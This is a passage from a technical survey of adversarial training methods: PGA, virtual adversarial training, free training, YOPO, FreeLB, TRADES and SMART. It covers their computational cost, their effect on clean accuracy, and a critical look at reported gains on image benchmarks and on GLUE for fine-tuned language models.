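where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Projection then shrinks the result to length ε if it has left the ball, without changing its direction. Repeated PGA steps are thus power iteration on the matrix I + αH.

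The matrix I + αH has the same eigenvectors as H, with eigenvalues 1 + αμᵢ. Its dominant eigenvector is still u₁, so both methods approach the same perturbation, but at different speeds. Each step of PGA multiplies the ratio of the u₁ component to the u₂ component by (1 + αμ₁)/(1 + αμ₂), while each step of power iteration multiplies it by μ₁/μ₂. As α grows, the first factor approaches the second and (I + αH)δ approaches the direction of Hδ, so power iteration is the limit of PGA for a very large step size.

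The earlier example had eigenvalues 4 and 1 and a starting vector with shares 0.6 and 0.8. One step gives the following shares after rescaling:

| Step size α | Share along u₁ | Share along u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.690 | 0.723 |
| 1 | 0.882 | 0.471 |
| 10 | 0.942 | 0.337 |
| Power iteration | 0.949 | 0.316 |

The gap is much wider in high dimensions. For an MNIST digit, power iteration removes the components along the many zero-eigenvalue directions in one multiplication, while PGA multiplies them by 1, so they shrink only relative to the others. A random start has a component of about 1/28 along u₁, and a step with αμ₁ = 1 only doubles it. This is one reason a single step is enough for Miyato's solver while PGA with modest steps needs several.

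The methods also compute gradients at different points. Miyato's solver computes the gradient at a perturbation of length 10⁻⁶ and then scales the direction to length ε, so it uses only the curvature at the clean input. PGA computes each gradient at the current δ, which may lie at the edge of the ball, so it can follow the loss where the quadratic approximation fails. The large-step limit holds only for the quadratic. On a real network, PGA with a huge step size would jump between points on the edge of the ball.

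### True label or virtual label

The two lines of work differ more in their loss than in their solver. Huang and colleagues had already written both losses in one notation. Let y be the distribution that puts all probability on the true label, p the prediction on the clean input and p̃ the prediction on the perturbed input. Minimax training minimises KL(y, p̃). Miyato's method, with λ = 1, minimises KL(y, p) + KL(p, p̃), and the second term does not contain y.

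The true-label and virtual attacks differ most clearly on an image that the network gets wrong. Suppose the network gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". The true-label attack raises "cat" further, and training then pushes the perturbed prediction towards "dog". The virtual attack looks for the largest change from the original prediction, which may well be a change towards "dog", and training then pushes the perturbed prediction back towards 0.9 for "cat". In virtual adversarial training, only the ordinary loss on the clean image corrects the mistake, and an unlabelled image has no such loss.

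| | Virtual adversarial training | Mądry's adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that δ maximises | Divergence from the clean prediction | Cross-entropy against the true label |
| Ball | L2 | L∞ |
| Search | One round of power iteration | 7 steps (CIFAR-10) or 40 steps (MNIST) |
| Separate loss on clean images | Yes, if labelled | No |
| Learns from unlabelled data | Yes | No |
| Main goal | Lower error on clean inputs | Robust accuracy |

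The number of steps needed depends on the goal. Miyato's group found that more than one power iteration did not improve clean accuracy, so a stronger search would have been wasted computation. For a defence, the strength of the search can decide the result; the one-step networks, for example, scored 0.0%. The search method can be chosen independently of the loss, so one can run PGA on the virtual adversarial loss. TRADES, a 2019 method, does this and keeps a cross-entropy term for the clean images.

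### The price in computation

With K steps of PGA, each training step takes K + 1 backpropagations. This comes to 8 for Mądry's CIFAR-10 networks and 41 for the MNIST network, compared with 3 for virtual adversarial training and 1 for ordinary training.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) give a finer count in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their unit is one forward pass, which computes a prediction. A backward pass that computes gradients for the parameters takes about two units, so ordinary training takes three. A backward pass for the input alone takes about one. Ten steps of PGA therefore take 20 units, and the clean prediction that TRADES compares against takes one more. The final loss, on the clean and perturbed images, takes two units forward and four backward. The total is 27 units, nine times as much as ordinary training.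 Mądry's seven-step version takes 17 units, nearly six times as much.

Researchers have since looked for inner loops that need less computation, such as FreeLB (2019) for language models. A single step from a random start needs the least, but its protection can collapse as shown in the 2017 table, a failure now known as catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, one-step training with a random start had a robust accuracy of 0.00%, compared with 53.70% for ten steps. The same one-step method had not collapsed on a smaller network. The best one-step variant in that comparison scored 50.07%.

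The gap between one-step and multi-step methods has since narrowed further for small networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a one-step method that collapses in half of its runs on an 18-layer network. With the safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and average robust accuracy under one strong attack was 50.44%, compared with 50.51% for a multi-step method.

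### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training had reduced the error on clean images for MNIST, but on ImageNet Kurakin and colleagues found that it lowered clean accuracy by about 0.8 points. Their explanation is that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps when labelled examples are few and overfitting is the main problem. On ImageNet, even good networks make many mistakes on the training images, and a regulariser can increase training error by more than it reduces overfitting.

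Multi-step training reduces accuracy much more. In Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiments, clean accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the wide network and 13.3 for the narrow one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 184 of the 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench by comparing each with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It was 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 for the L2 ball of radius 0.5, a weaker threat. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a score for the exact one. Exact matches alone give average losses of 4.0 to 14.0 points, so the approximation doesn't fully explain the loss.

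### Image robustness today

The most robust networks on RobustBench in July 2026, according to Bunzel, were these:

| Dataset and L∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen by 31 points since Mądry's network, and clean accuracy by more than six. The three leading models all use *MeanSparse* (2024), which is applied after adversarial training. Before each activation function, it inserts an operation that blocks small variations of a feature around its average value. The idea is that attackers exploit these variations, which matter little for classification.

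Most of the progress came before that step, from larger networks and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 without it, using ten steps of PGA, a much larger network than Mądry's and 500 million training samples, nearly all of them from generative models. The inner loop has changed little. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) centres on four robust ImageNet classifiers trained with three steps at ε = 4/255.

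Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the limits of this approach. They trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best network needed.

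To find out where the missing 10% comes from, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the perturbed versions, and the researchers judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some showed a different one. If people get all the other test images right, average human accuracy on the perturbed test set is about 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. Three raters from the research team are a small and not quite independent sample, but the result suggests that at 8/255 the norm ball already contains pictures whose true label has changed, so the minimax objective trains the network to misclassify them.

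Few researchers now seem to be improving these numbers. Bunzel notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024. *Position* (2025), an essay on adversarial machine learning, describes progress as slow even on "toy" problems such as small image perturbations, and often held back by weak evaluations. By its account, the field has moved on to large language models, where researchers find it harder to define attacks, defend against them and measure the results.

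## FreeLB, 2019: multi-step perturbations in language model fine-tuning

By 2019, work on language understanding usually started from a pre-trained model such as BERT or RoBERTa, a large network that had already learned to fill in missing words in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a labelled dataset for one task, often for only a few passes over the data. Zhu and colleagues wanted to add projected gradient ascent (PGA) to fine-tuning. Like Miyato's group, they aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not security.

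The obstacle was computation, because K ascent steps require K + 1 passes through the network for every update. Even on CIFAR-10, Mądry's seven-step training took about four days on one graphics processor (GPU). One group needed 53 GPUs to train robust ImageNet classifiers, and another needed 128. A large language model takes far more computation per pass than a CIFAR-10 classifier.

Two shortcuts from image research reduce this computation by using gradients that PGA discards. Backpropagation works from the loss back to the input, layer by layer, so computing the input gradient already includes most of the computation needed for the parameter gradients. PGA uses only the input gradient in its K ascent steps and computes parameter gradients once, at the end.

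### Free adversarial training

In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) use each backward pass at the current perturbation δ to take a descent step on the parameters θ and an ascent step on δ at the same time. Since one ascent step per image makes a weak attack, they train on each batch m times in a row and divide the number of epochs (passes over the dataset) by m, which keeps the total number of backward passes the same as in ordinary training. The last perturbation of one batch becomes the starting perturbation of the next, although it was made for different images.

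On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained with the free method at m = 8 had a clean accuracy of 85.96% and a robust accuracy of 46.82% against 20 steps of PGA, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for Mądry's seven-step training. Training took 785 minutes with the free method, 5,418 with seven steps and 780 without perturbations. The results on ImageNet were more mixed. At ε = 4 on the 0–255 scale, a 50-layer network trained with m = 4 had a robust accuracy of 31.8%, compared with 36.3% for two-step PGA training, which took about three and a half times as long.

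The method takes no longer than ordinary training only if the ordinary run is long. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that it still needed more than ten hours for CIFAR-10, while an ordinary classifier can be trained in minutes. Even so, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains its robust models with the method, and *SORA* (2026) uses it as a baseline.

Zhu and colleagues objected to the simultaneous updates because each new δ and θ is computed from the other's old value, which they call the stale gradient problem. Suppose the loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, and training starts at θ = 0.1 and δ = 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the descent step moves θ to −0.1. The ascent step uses the old θ, which is positive, so δ stays at 1. But for the new θ, the loss is highest at δ = −1 and lowest at δ = 1, so the next parameter update trains on the least harmful perturbation.

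It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024) presents theory and experiments suggesting that the simultaneous updates may actually help a network carry its robustness over from training images to new ones.

### YOPO

The other shortcut starts from the fact that a perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, split the gradient for δ into two factors by the chain rule:

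gradient for δ = p · (Jacobian of the first layer)

where p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing p takes a full pass through the network, but the other factor takes almost nothing. YOPO therefore computes p, freezes it, and updates δ n times using only the first layer. It repeats this m times, adds up the parameter gradients from the m full passes, and changes θ once. YOPO-5-3, for example, makes 15 updates to δ with five full passes.

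Free adversarial training is nearly the same as YOPO with n = 1, except that YOPO delays updating θ. Zhang and colleagues chose the delay because of momentum, the running average of past gradients that most optimisers keep. They think momentum should build up across different batches, and that building it up over several perturbed copies of one batch leads to serious overfitting.

| Training (wide residual network, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20 steps) | Minutes |
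|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.03% | 0.00% | 233 |
| PGA, 3 steps | 90.07% | 39.18% | 1,134 |
| PGA, 10 steps | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

Cutting the number of PGA steps is a poor alternative, since training with three steps took more than twice as long as YOPO-5-3 and gave almost nine points less robust accuracy. But it is doubtful that YOPO-5-3 gives higher robust accuracy than free training. Shafahi and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same network and batch size and m = 10, and free training reached 48.03%.

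Zhu and colleagues found a flaw in the explanation for YOPO. If the first layer is linear, as a convolution is, its Jacobian is the same at every point. Because p is also frozen, all n updates point in the same direction and amount to one step that is n times as long. The theory behind YOPO also assumes a twice-differentiable network, which excludes the ReLU networks in the experiments. The measured accuracies still stand, but the reason for them is unclear.

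### The FreeLB algorithm

FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", keeps YOPO's single parameter update and drops the extra first-layer steps. Let X be the embeddings of all the tokens in a text, with N numbers in total. As in Miyato's method for text, ε limits the L2 norm of the perturbation δ over the whole text. FreeLB processes each batch as follows.

1. Draw a random start δ₀, with every entry uniform between −ε/√N and ε/√N. Set the running gradient G to zero.
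2. Run the model forward and backward on X + δ, with the true label y. This gives the gradient of the loss for θ and the gradient g for δ.
3. Add 1/K of the gradient for θ to G.
4. Move the perturbation a distance α up the gradient, δ ← δ + α·g/‖g‖, and project it back into the ball if it has left.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K passes.
6. Update the parameters once, θ ← θ − τG, where τ is the learning rate.

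The model stays fixed during steps 2 to 5, so every ascent step uses gradients computed at the current parameters. FreeLB perturbs only the token embeddings, not the vectors that BERT adds to them to mark each token's position and sentence. It also skips the embedding normalisation that Miyato's group had used to keep the perturbations from becoming insignificant during training. Skipping it is probably safer in fine-tuning, which starts from embeddings of a settled size and lasts only a few epochs.

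FreeLB takes about as much compute as PGA with the same K, even though it makes K passes per update and PGA makes K + 1. In the finer count that Bartoldson and colleagues use, a full pass takes 3 units if it yields parameter gradients and 2 if it yields only the input gradient. With K = 3, FreeLB takes three passes of 3 units, or 9. PGA takes three passes of 2 units for the search and one of 3 units for the update, which is also 9. Ordinary fine-tuning takes 3. FreeLB's gain over PGA is the extra parameter gradients, which it gets for about the same compute.

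Even a threefold increase in computation can be too much. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition on separating logical form from content, reports the same ranking score, 57.53, for FreeLB and for a penalty based on KL divergence that needs less computation. When the team moved to a larger model, they dropped FreeLB because of its repeated passes.

### What the averaged objective trains on

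PGA training lowers the loss at one point, the end of the search. FreeLB lowers the average loss along the path of the search. Zhu and colleagues write the objective as

min over θ of E[ (1/K) · Σ max over δₜ in Iₜ of L(X + δₜ, y, θ) ], with t from 0 to K − 1

Here Iₜ is the set of perturbations that are within αt of the random start and no longer than ε. At t = 0 it contains only the random start, and the allowed distance from that start grows by α with each step. The search only approximates these maxima, as in any use of PGA.

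An ordinary training step on a batch K times as large, containing K perturbed copies of each text, would give the same update. A batch of 32 sentences with K = 3 acts like a batch of 96, which explains the "LB" (large batch) in the name. But the copies all come from the same 32 sentences, so the larger batch does not reduce the noise from sampling those sentences.

Zhu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect better accuracy from FreeLB. An earlier result shows that a learning method whose output stays the same under T transformations of the input can have a generalisation error up to √T times smaller. FreeLB encourages stability at up to K distances from the clean text, while PGA does so at only one. With K = 3, the error would be at most 1.73 times smaller. Zhu and colleagues offer this argument as an intuition, and the √T factor is a best case because perturbations along one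 short path are very similar.

The sum stops at K − 1, so the model never trains on the δ produced by the last ascent step. With K = 3, training uses the random start and the points after one and two ascent steps. With K = 2, which Zhu and colleagues chose for four of the eight GLUE tasks in their table of settings, half of the gradient is computed at the random start and half after a single ascent step.

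The perturbations are also mild. Each entry of the random start is drawn uniformly between −ε/√N and ε/√N and has variance ε²/(3N), so the start has a length of about ε/√3, or 0.58ε. On the RTE task, FreeLB used ε = 0.15, α = 0.03 and K = 3. The start is then about 0.087 long, and two steps of 0.03 can lengthen it to at most 0.147, which is still inside the ball. The projection therefore never acts on a point the model trains on, and ε mainly sets the size of the random start. The mild perturbations may partly explain why FreeLB raised accuracy on clean text while Mądry's training had lowered it on clean images, though Zhu's group did not test this.

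FreeLB's original settings have become standard. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses them for its FreeLB baseline, with K = 3 and radii between 0.15 and 0.6.

### One dropout mask for all K steps

RoBERTa uses dropout during fine-tuning, so each pass normally switches off a different random set of units. Each ascent step is then computed on a different thinned network, and a δ that increases the loss of one may not increase the loss of the next. This is similar to the stale gradient problem, except that the dropout mask changes instead of the parameters.

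Zhu and colleagues therefore draw one dropout mask per batch and keep it for all K steps of the perturbation search. Ordinary dropout training minimises the average loss over random masks, estimating it from one mask at a time. Keeping the mask fixed lets FreeLB do the same for the adversarial loss.

With K = 3 on RTE, median accuracy over five runs was 85.61% for ordinary fine-tuning, 87.14% for FreeLB with changing masks and 88.13% with a fixed one. On CoLA the three scores were 67.57, 69.31 and 71.12. The fixed mask accounts for about 40% of the gain on RTE and half on CoLA. The standard deviations between runs are around one point, so these shares are rough.

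### Scores on GLUE

GLUE is a collection of nine language tasks with hidden test labels and a public leaderboard. In RTE the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. CoLA's score is a correlation between the model's predictions and the true labels, multiplied by 100, so random guessing gives about 0.

On the test sets, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base, a smaller model, from 78.3 to 79.4. About two thirds of the total improvement came from RTE, which rose by 3.7 points, and CoLA, which rose by 2.4. The score fell on one task, paraphrase recognition (MRPC). With an ensemble of seven fine-tuned models for each task, RoBERTa-large's overall score rose from 88.5 to 88.8.

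Zhu and colleagues also compared methods on the development sets, which are labelled examples not used for training. The table gives medians over five runs of RoBERTa-large that differ only in the random seed, with the spread in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary | PGA | Free | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 85.61 (1.7) | 87.41 (0.9) | 86.69 (15) | 88.13 (1.2) |
| CoLA | 67.57 (1.3) | 69.67 (1.2) | 68.80 (1.3) | 71.12 (0.9) |
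| MRPC | 90.69 (0.5) | 90.93 (0.2) | 90.69 (0.4) | 91.42 (0.7) |
| STS-B (similarity) | 92.20 (0.2) | 92.43 (7) | 92.40 (0.3) | 92.67 (0.08) |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 96.56 (0.3) | 96.44 (0.1) | 96.10 (0.2) | 96.79 (0.2) |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 92.2 | 92.49 (0.07) | 92.48 (0.08) | 92.60 (0.03) |
| QNLI (question answering) | 94.7 | 94.87 (0.2) | 94.66 (0.2) | 94.98 (0.2) |
| MNLI (inference) | 90.2 | 90.53 (0.2) | 90.02 (0.2) | 90.61 (0.1) |

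The ordinary scores without a spread come from the RoBERTa paper. The two very large spreads, for free training on RTE and for PGA on STS-B, each come from one run out of five that failed to converge. The FreeLB paper labels the spreads as variances in this comparison but as standard deviations in another that repeats some of the numbers. Standard deviations seem more likely.

ALBERT, a stronger model, also scored higher with FreeLB on all eight tasks, by 0.1 to 1.7 points, though its baseline scores come from another paper. Gains outside GLUE were modest. On ARC, a set of school science questions, test accuracy rose from 84.13% to 84.81% on the easy part and from 64.44% to 65.36% on the hard part. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions that need everyday knowledge, development accuracy was 1.25 points above Zhu's own baseline and 0.4 above the published one, while test accuracy was 72.2%,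 compared with a published 72.1%.

### The gains against run-to-run variation

The largest gains came on some of the smallest datasets, where chance also affects results the most. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) gives the size of RTE's development set as 278 examples. FreeLB's lead of 2.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning therefore amounts to seven examples, and its lead over PGA to two.

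FreeLB's gains over ordinary fine-tuning are 2.5 points on RTE, 3.6 on CoLA and 0.7 on MRPC. If the spreads are standard deviations, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.9 points on RTE, 0.7 on CoLA and 0.4 on MRPC, and medians are somewhat noisier. So the gain is very probably real on CoLA and probably real on RTE, but could be luck on MRPC. The RTE gain shrinks to 1.5 points when measured against RoBERTa's published score of 86.6 instead of Zhu's own run of the baseline.

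Other researchers have measured how unstable fine-tuning is on such tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance across five seeds of 18.22 on RTE (a standard deviation of more than four points) but only 0.07 on QQP. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best of many runs scores well above the average run, especially on small datasets.

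Better training settings remove part of this instability. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on RTE with 25 seeds. The usual recipe gave an average accuracy of 50.9%, slightly worse than always choosing the more common label. Training for 20 epochs instead of three, and restoring an optimiser correction that the recipe had left out, raised the average to 67.3%. That increase is far larger than any perturbation method has added on this task. The optimiser correction mattered less for RoBERTa, and Zhu's RoBERTa baseline was not failing in this way. A gain from FreeLB is still weak evidence for the method unless the baseline is well trained.

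FreeLB's lead over plain PGA is small, but it appears on all eight tasks. If the two methods were equally good, the same one would lead on all eight only once in 128 such comparisons. A stronger objection is that Zhu and colleagues list the best ε, α and K they found for FreeLB on each task, and ran PGA and free training with the same α and K. PGA might have done better with its own settings, so the comparison favours FreeLB to an unknown degree.

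The comparison with YOPO has a similar weakness, because Zhu and colleagues did not search for YOPO's best settings. Since the embedding layer feeds into nonlinear layers, they treated everything up to the end of the first transformer block (one of the model's repeated layers) as YOPO's "first layer", which avoids the degenerate case. They also divided the step size by n. With three full passes and either two or three inner steps, YOPO scored below FreeLB on all three tasks: 87.05 in both settings on RTE, 70.40 and 69.91 on CoLA, and 90.44 and 90.69 on MRPC. In a further test on the other five tasks, they left the step size undivided, and the gap was mostly 0.1 points or less, except on SST-2. At the least, the extra inner steps did not help enough to justify computing them.

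### How far the loss can rise near a text

Zhu and colleagues also measured whether FreeLB makes a model more stable around each input, which is what the method is supposed to do. For a text X they estimated

ΔL = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(X + δ, y, θ) − L(X, y, θ)

with 2,000 steps of PGA, far more than in training. As a check, they ran the search from 100 random starts and found almost the same value each time. This agrees with what Mądry's group had found on images, and suggests that the search comes close to the true maximum.

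They kept only the development examples that all the models classified correctly, 227 for RTE, 850 for CoLA and 355 for MRPC. The radius differed from text to text. They started slightly above the training radius and reduced it until a reference model gave the right answer everywhere the search could reach. Such a choice favours the reference model, so they did it once with the FreeLB model as the reference and once with the PGA model. The median rises were nearly the same both times. With FreeLB as the reference they were:

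| Training | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00051 | 0.00061 | 0.0102 |
| PGA | 0.00047 | 0.01282 | 0.0057 |
| FreeLB | 0.00030 | 0.00014 | 0.0036 |

FreeLB has the smallest rise in loss on all three tasks. On CoLA the PGA model's rise is about twenty times the ordinary model's, but its loss on clean sentences was also much higher. All the rises in the table are tiny. A rise of 0.0005 lowers the probability of the right label from 0.9995 to 0.9990, so even the ordinary model's predictions barely change on a typical text.

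An attacker would be interested in the exceptional texts, and the test can't be used to rank FreeLB and PGA on those. On RTE, with FreeLB as the reference, the standard deviation of the rise was 0.16 for FreeLB and 1.01 for PGA. With PGA as the reference, it was 1.11 for FreeLB and 0.18 for PGA. The procedure guarantees that the model used to set the radii has few texts with a large rise.

Zhu and colleagues connect this stability to better accuracy, but the models' scores followed the order of their stability only on RTE. On CoLA, the FreeLB model was the most stable and scored highest, at 71.40, but the PGA model was by far the least stable and still beat the ordinary model, 70.84 to 69.91. On MRPC, the loss rose most around the ordinary model's inputs, yet that model scored highest, at 91.67, while the PGA and FreeLB models both scored 91.17. Three models on three tasks are too few to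 show whether stability causes the gains.

FreeLB perturbs word embeddings, and the resulting vectors match no actual words. Zhu and colleagues call their adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can move embeddings in ways that edits cannot. This is true only if the ball of allowed perturbations is large enough to contain the embeddings of the edited text, which they did not check. On the altered texts of *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), RoBERTa-large averaged 50.47% with FreeLB and 50.21% without it.

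## Label-free regularisers for language models, 2019–2021

Between 2019 and 2021, several groups kept Miyato's label-free loss but searched for the perturbation with projected gradient ascent (PGA) instead of power iteration. The first work was on images, to defend against adversarial attacks. Within a year, researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft used the same combination to fine-tune language models, mostly for better accuracy on ordinary text.

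### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the mistakes that a classifier makes under attack. It may get the clean image wrong already, which they call a natural error. Or it may get the clean image right while its decision boundary runs within ε of it, so that some allowed perturbation changes the answer. They call this a boundary error. No image falls into both groups, so

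robust error = natural error + boundary error

Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%. Its natural error was therefore 12.7%, its robust error 54.2% and its boundary error 41.5%. Most of its failures under attack were on images that it classified correctly when they were not attacked.

Lowering one of the two errors can raise the other. In an example from the same paper, the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, divided into intervals of width ε with alternating true labels. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, the lowest possible. The example is artificial because the true label changes within ε, which a sensible choice of radius should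 prevent.

Counting mistakes gives no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced both errors with smooth upper bounds. With two classes, let f(x) be a score whose sign is the answer. The product f(x)·f(x + δ) is negative exactly when δ flips the answer. They bound the boundary error by the average over x of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x)·f(x + δ) )

up to a scaling of the product, where φ is an ordinary classification loss such as log₂(1 + e^(−a)). This loss is never negative, and it is at least 1 when the product a is zero or less. If the score is 2 on the clean image and −0.5 on the perturbed one, a is −1 and the loss is about 1.9. The average therefore can't be smaller than the share of images whose answer an attacker can flip. They also prove that, in the worst case, nobody can tighten their overall bound on the robust error.

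This expression does not include the true label. Like Miyato's loss, the bound compares the network's prediction at an input with its prediction at a nearby input, and it gives a reason for doing so that the 2015 and 2017 papers lacked.

### TRADES

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues train on

min over θ of E[ L(x, y, θ) + λ · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(y | x, θ), p(y | x + δ, θ) ) ]

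"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" introduces TRADES and describes its extension from two classes to many as a heuristic. The paper writes the regularisation weight as 1/λ, so a larger λ means weaker regularisation. It uses cross-entropy in the second term of the loss, although most later descriptions use the KL divergence. The two differ by the entropy of the clean prediction. This does not affect the search for δ, which leaves the clean prediction fixed, but when θ is updated, the extra entropy term rewards confident predictions.

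TRADES starts its search for a perturbation from the clean image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, because the gradient is zero at the clean image. On CIFAR-10 it then takes ten signed-gradient steps of size 0.007 in an L∞ ball of radius 0.031, or about 8/255. Miyato's group had used an L2 ball, a single round of power iteration and a fixed clean prediction. The TRADES pseudocode instead differentiates both predictions when it updates the parameters, so the clean prediction can move towards the perturbed one, which may partly explain the method's loss of clean accuracy.

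| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, λ = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

At λ = 1, TRADES had slightly higher clean and robust accuracy than Mądry's training. At λ = 6, its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower than Mądry's and its robust accuracy 9.6 points higher, and an attack with 1,000 steps lowered its robust accuracy only to 56.43%. A regulariser that compared predictions on clean images with predictions on images with random noise kept 94.64% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 0.15%. TRADES also won a 2018 competition on black-box attacks, where attackers see only the predicted labels, against about 2,000 submissions.

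The weight λ controls the trade-off between the two errors. On a smaller network, raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising it further to 5 brought them to 81.7% and 50.6%. Mądry's objective has no such weight, since it trains on one loss that mixes both errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that the second term could also be used with unlabelled images, because it needs no label.

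### SMART: the same loss on word embeddings

In *SMART*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) used this regulariser to fine-tune BERT and RoBERTa. They credit it to Miyato's group and to TRADES, and believed they were the first to use it on a pre-trained language model. They worried about overfitting because the models have hundreds of millions of parameters, some datasets have only a few thousand examples, and large updates can quickly destroy what a model learned in pre-training.

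Let X be the embeddings of a text, p the prediction on X, and p̃ the prediction on X + δ. SMART adds to the ordinary loss

λ · average over texts of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ KL(p̃, p) + KL(p, p̃) ]

SMART's loss for classification is the symmetrised KL divergence, which is the sum of the two directions. In the earlier example, where a perturbation moves the prediction from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the two directions give 0.23 and 0.31, so the loss is 0.54. For tasks that predict a number instead of a class, such as rating the similarity of two sentences, SMART uses the squared difference of the two outputs. Near the clean input, each direction of the KL divergence is about ½δᵀHδ, so symmetrising only doubles the loss there, which doubling λ would also do.

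For each batch, the ascent loop works as follows.

1. Draw a random start δ with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ in every entry.
2. Compute the gradient g of the symmetrised divergence at X + δ, and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
3. Add η = 10⁻³ times this rescaled gradient to δ, then clip every entry to the range from −ε to ε, with ε = 10⁻⁵.
4. Update the parameters on the ordinary loss, the regulariser at this δ, and a third term that keeps successive versions of the model close together.

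Jiang and colleagues ran steps 2 and 3 once because repeating them brought only a minor improvement. They chose the L∞ ball because the same ε then suits sentences of any length, while an L2 radius would have to grow with the number of words.

### A step a hundred times the radius

The step size η is a hundred times the radius ε, so clipping puts any entry whose gradient is larger in magnitude than about 1% of the largest at the edge of the box. For example, if four entries of the rescaled gradient are 1, 0.3, −0.05 and 0.004, then, ignoring the random start, the step changes the corresponding entries of the perturbation by 10⁻³, 3·10⁻⁴, −5·10⁻⁵ and 4·10⁻⁶. After clipping, they are 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁵, −10⁻⁵ and 4·10⁻⁶.

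A 100-token text has 102,400 embedding values in RoBERTa-large. If their gradients followed a normal distribution, the largest would be about 4.4 standard deviations from zero, and around 96% of the entries would be more than 1% as large in magnitude. Real gradients probably have more extreme values, which would lower that share. Still, the resulting perturbation is close to ε·sign(g), which is Goodfellow's fast gradient sign step applied to Miyato's divergence.

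Close to the clean input, g is proportional to H times the random start, so one such step amounts to one round of power iteration followed by taking signs. On a task with two classes or one numerical output, H has a single nonzero eigenvalue, so the step finds the exact maximum of δᵀHδ in an L∞ ball. Of the eight GLUE tasks that Jiang and colleagues used, only MNLI, which has three classes, is not covered by this argument.

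The settings that Jiang and colleagues published are hard to reconcile with the strength of the effect. Moving each of the 102,400 embedding values by 10⁻⁵ gives a perturbation of L2 length 0.0032, while FreeLB's random start on RTE was about 0.087 long. At this size the penalty should depend almost entirely on λε², so raising ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ should do nearly as much as raising λ from 1 to 100. Jiang and colleagues saw only slight differences from the change in ε, but describe the regularisation as unreasonably strong once λ reaches 100. Perhaps these ranges are only rough, or their software scaled the perturbation differently from the printed algorithm.

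### The proximal term

The third term in SMART's loss limits how far an update may change the model's predictions. It is

μ · average over texts of the symmetrised KL divergence between the predictions of θ and θ̃

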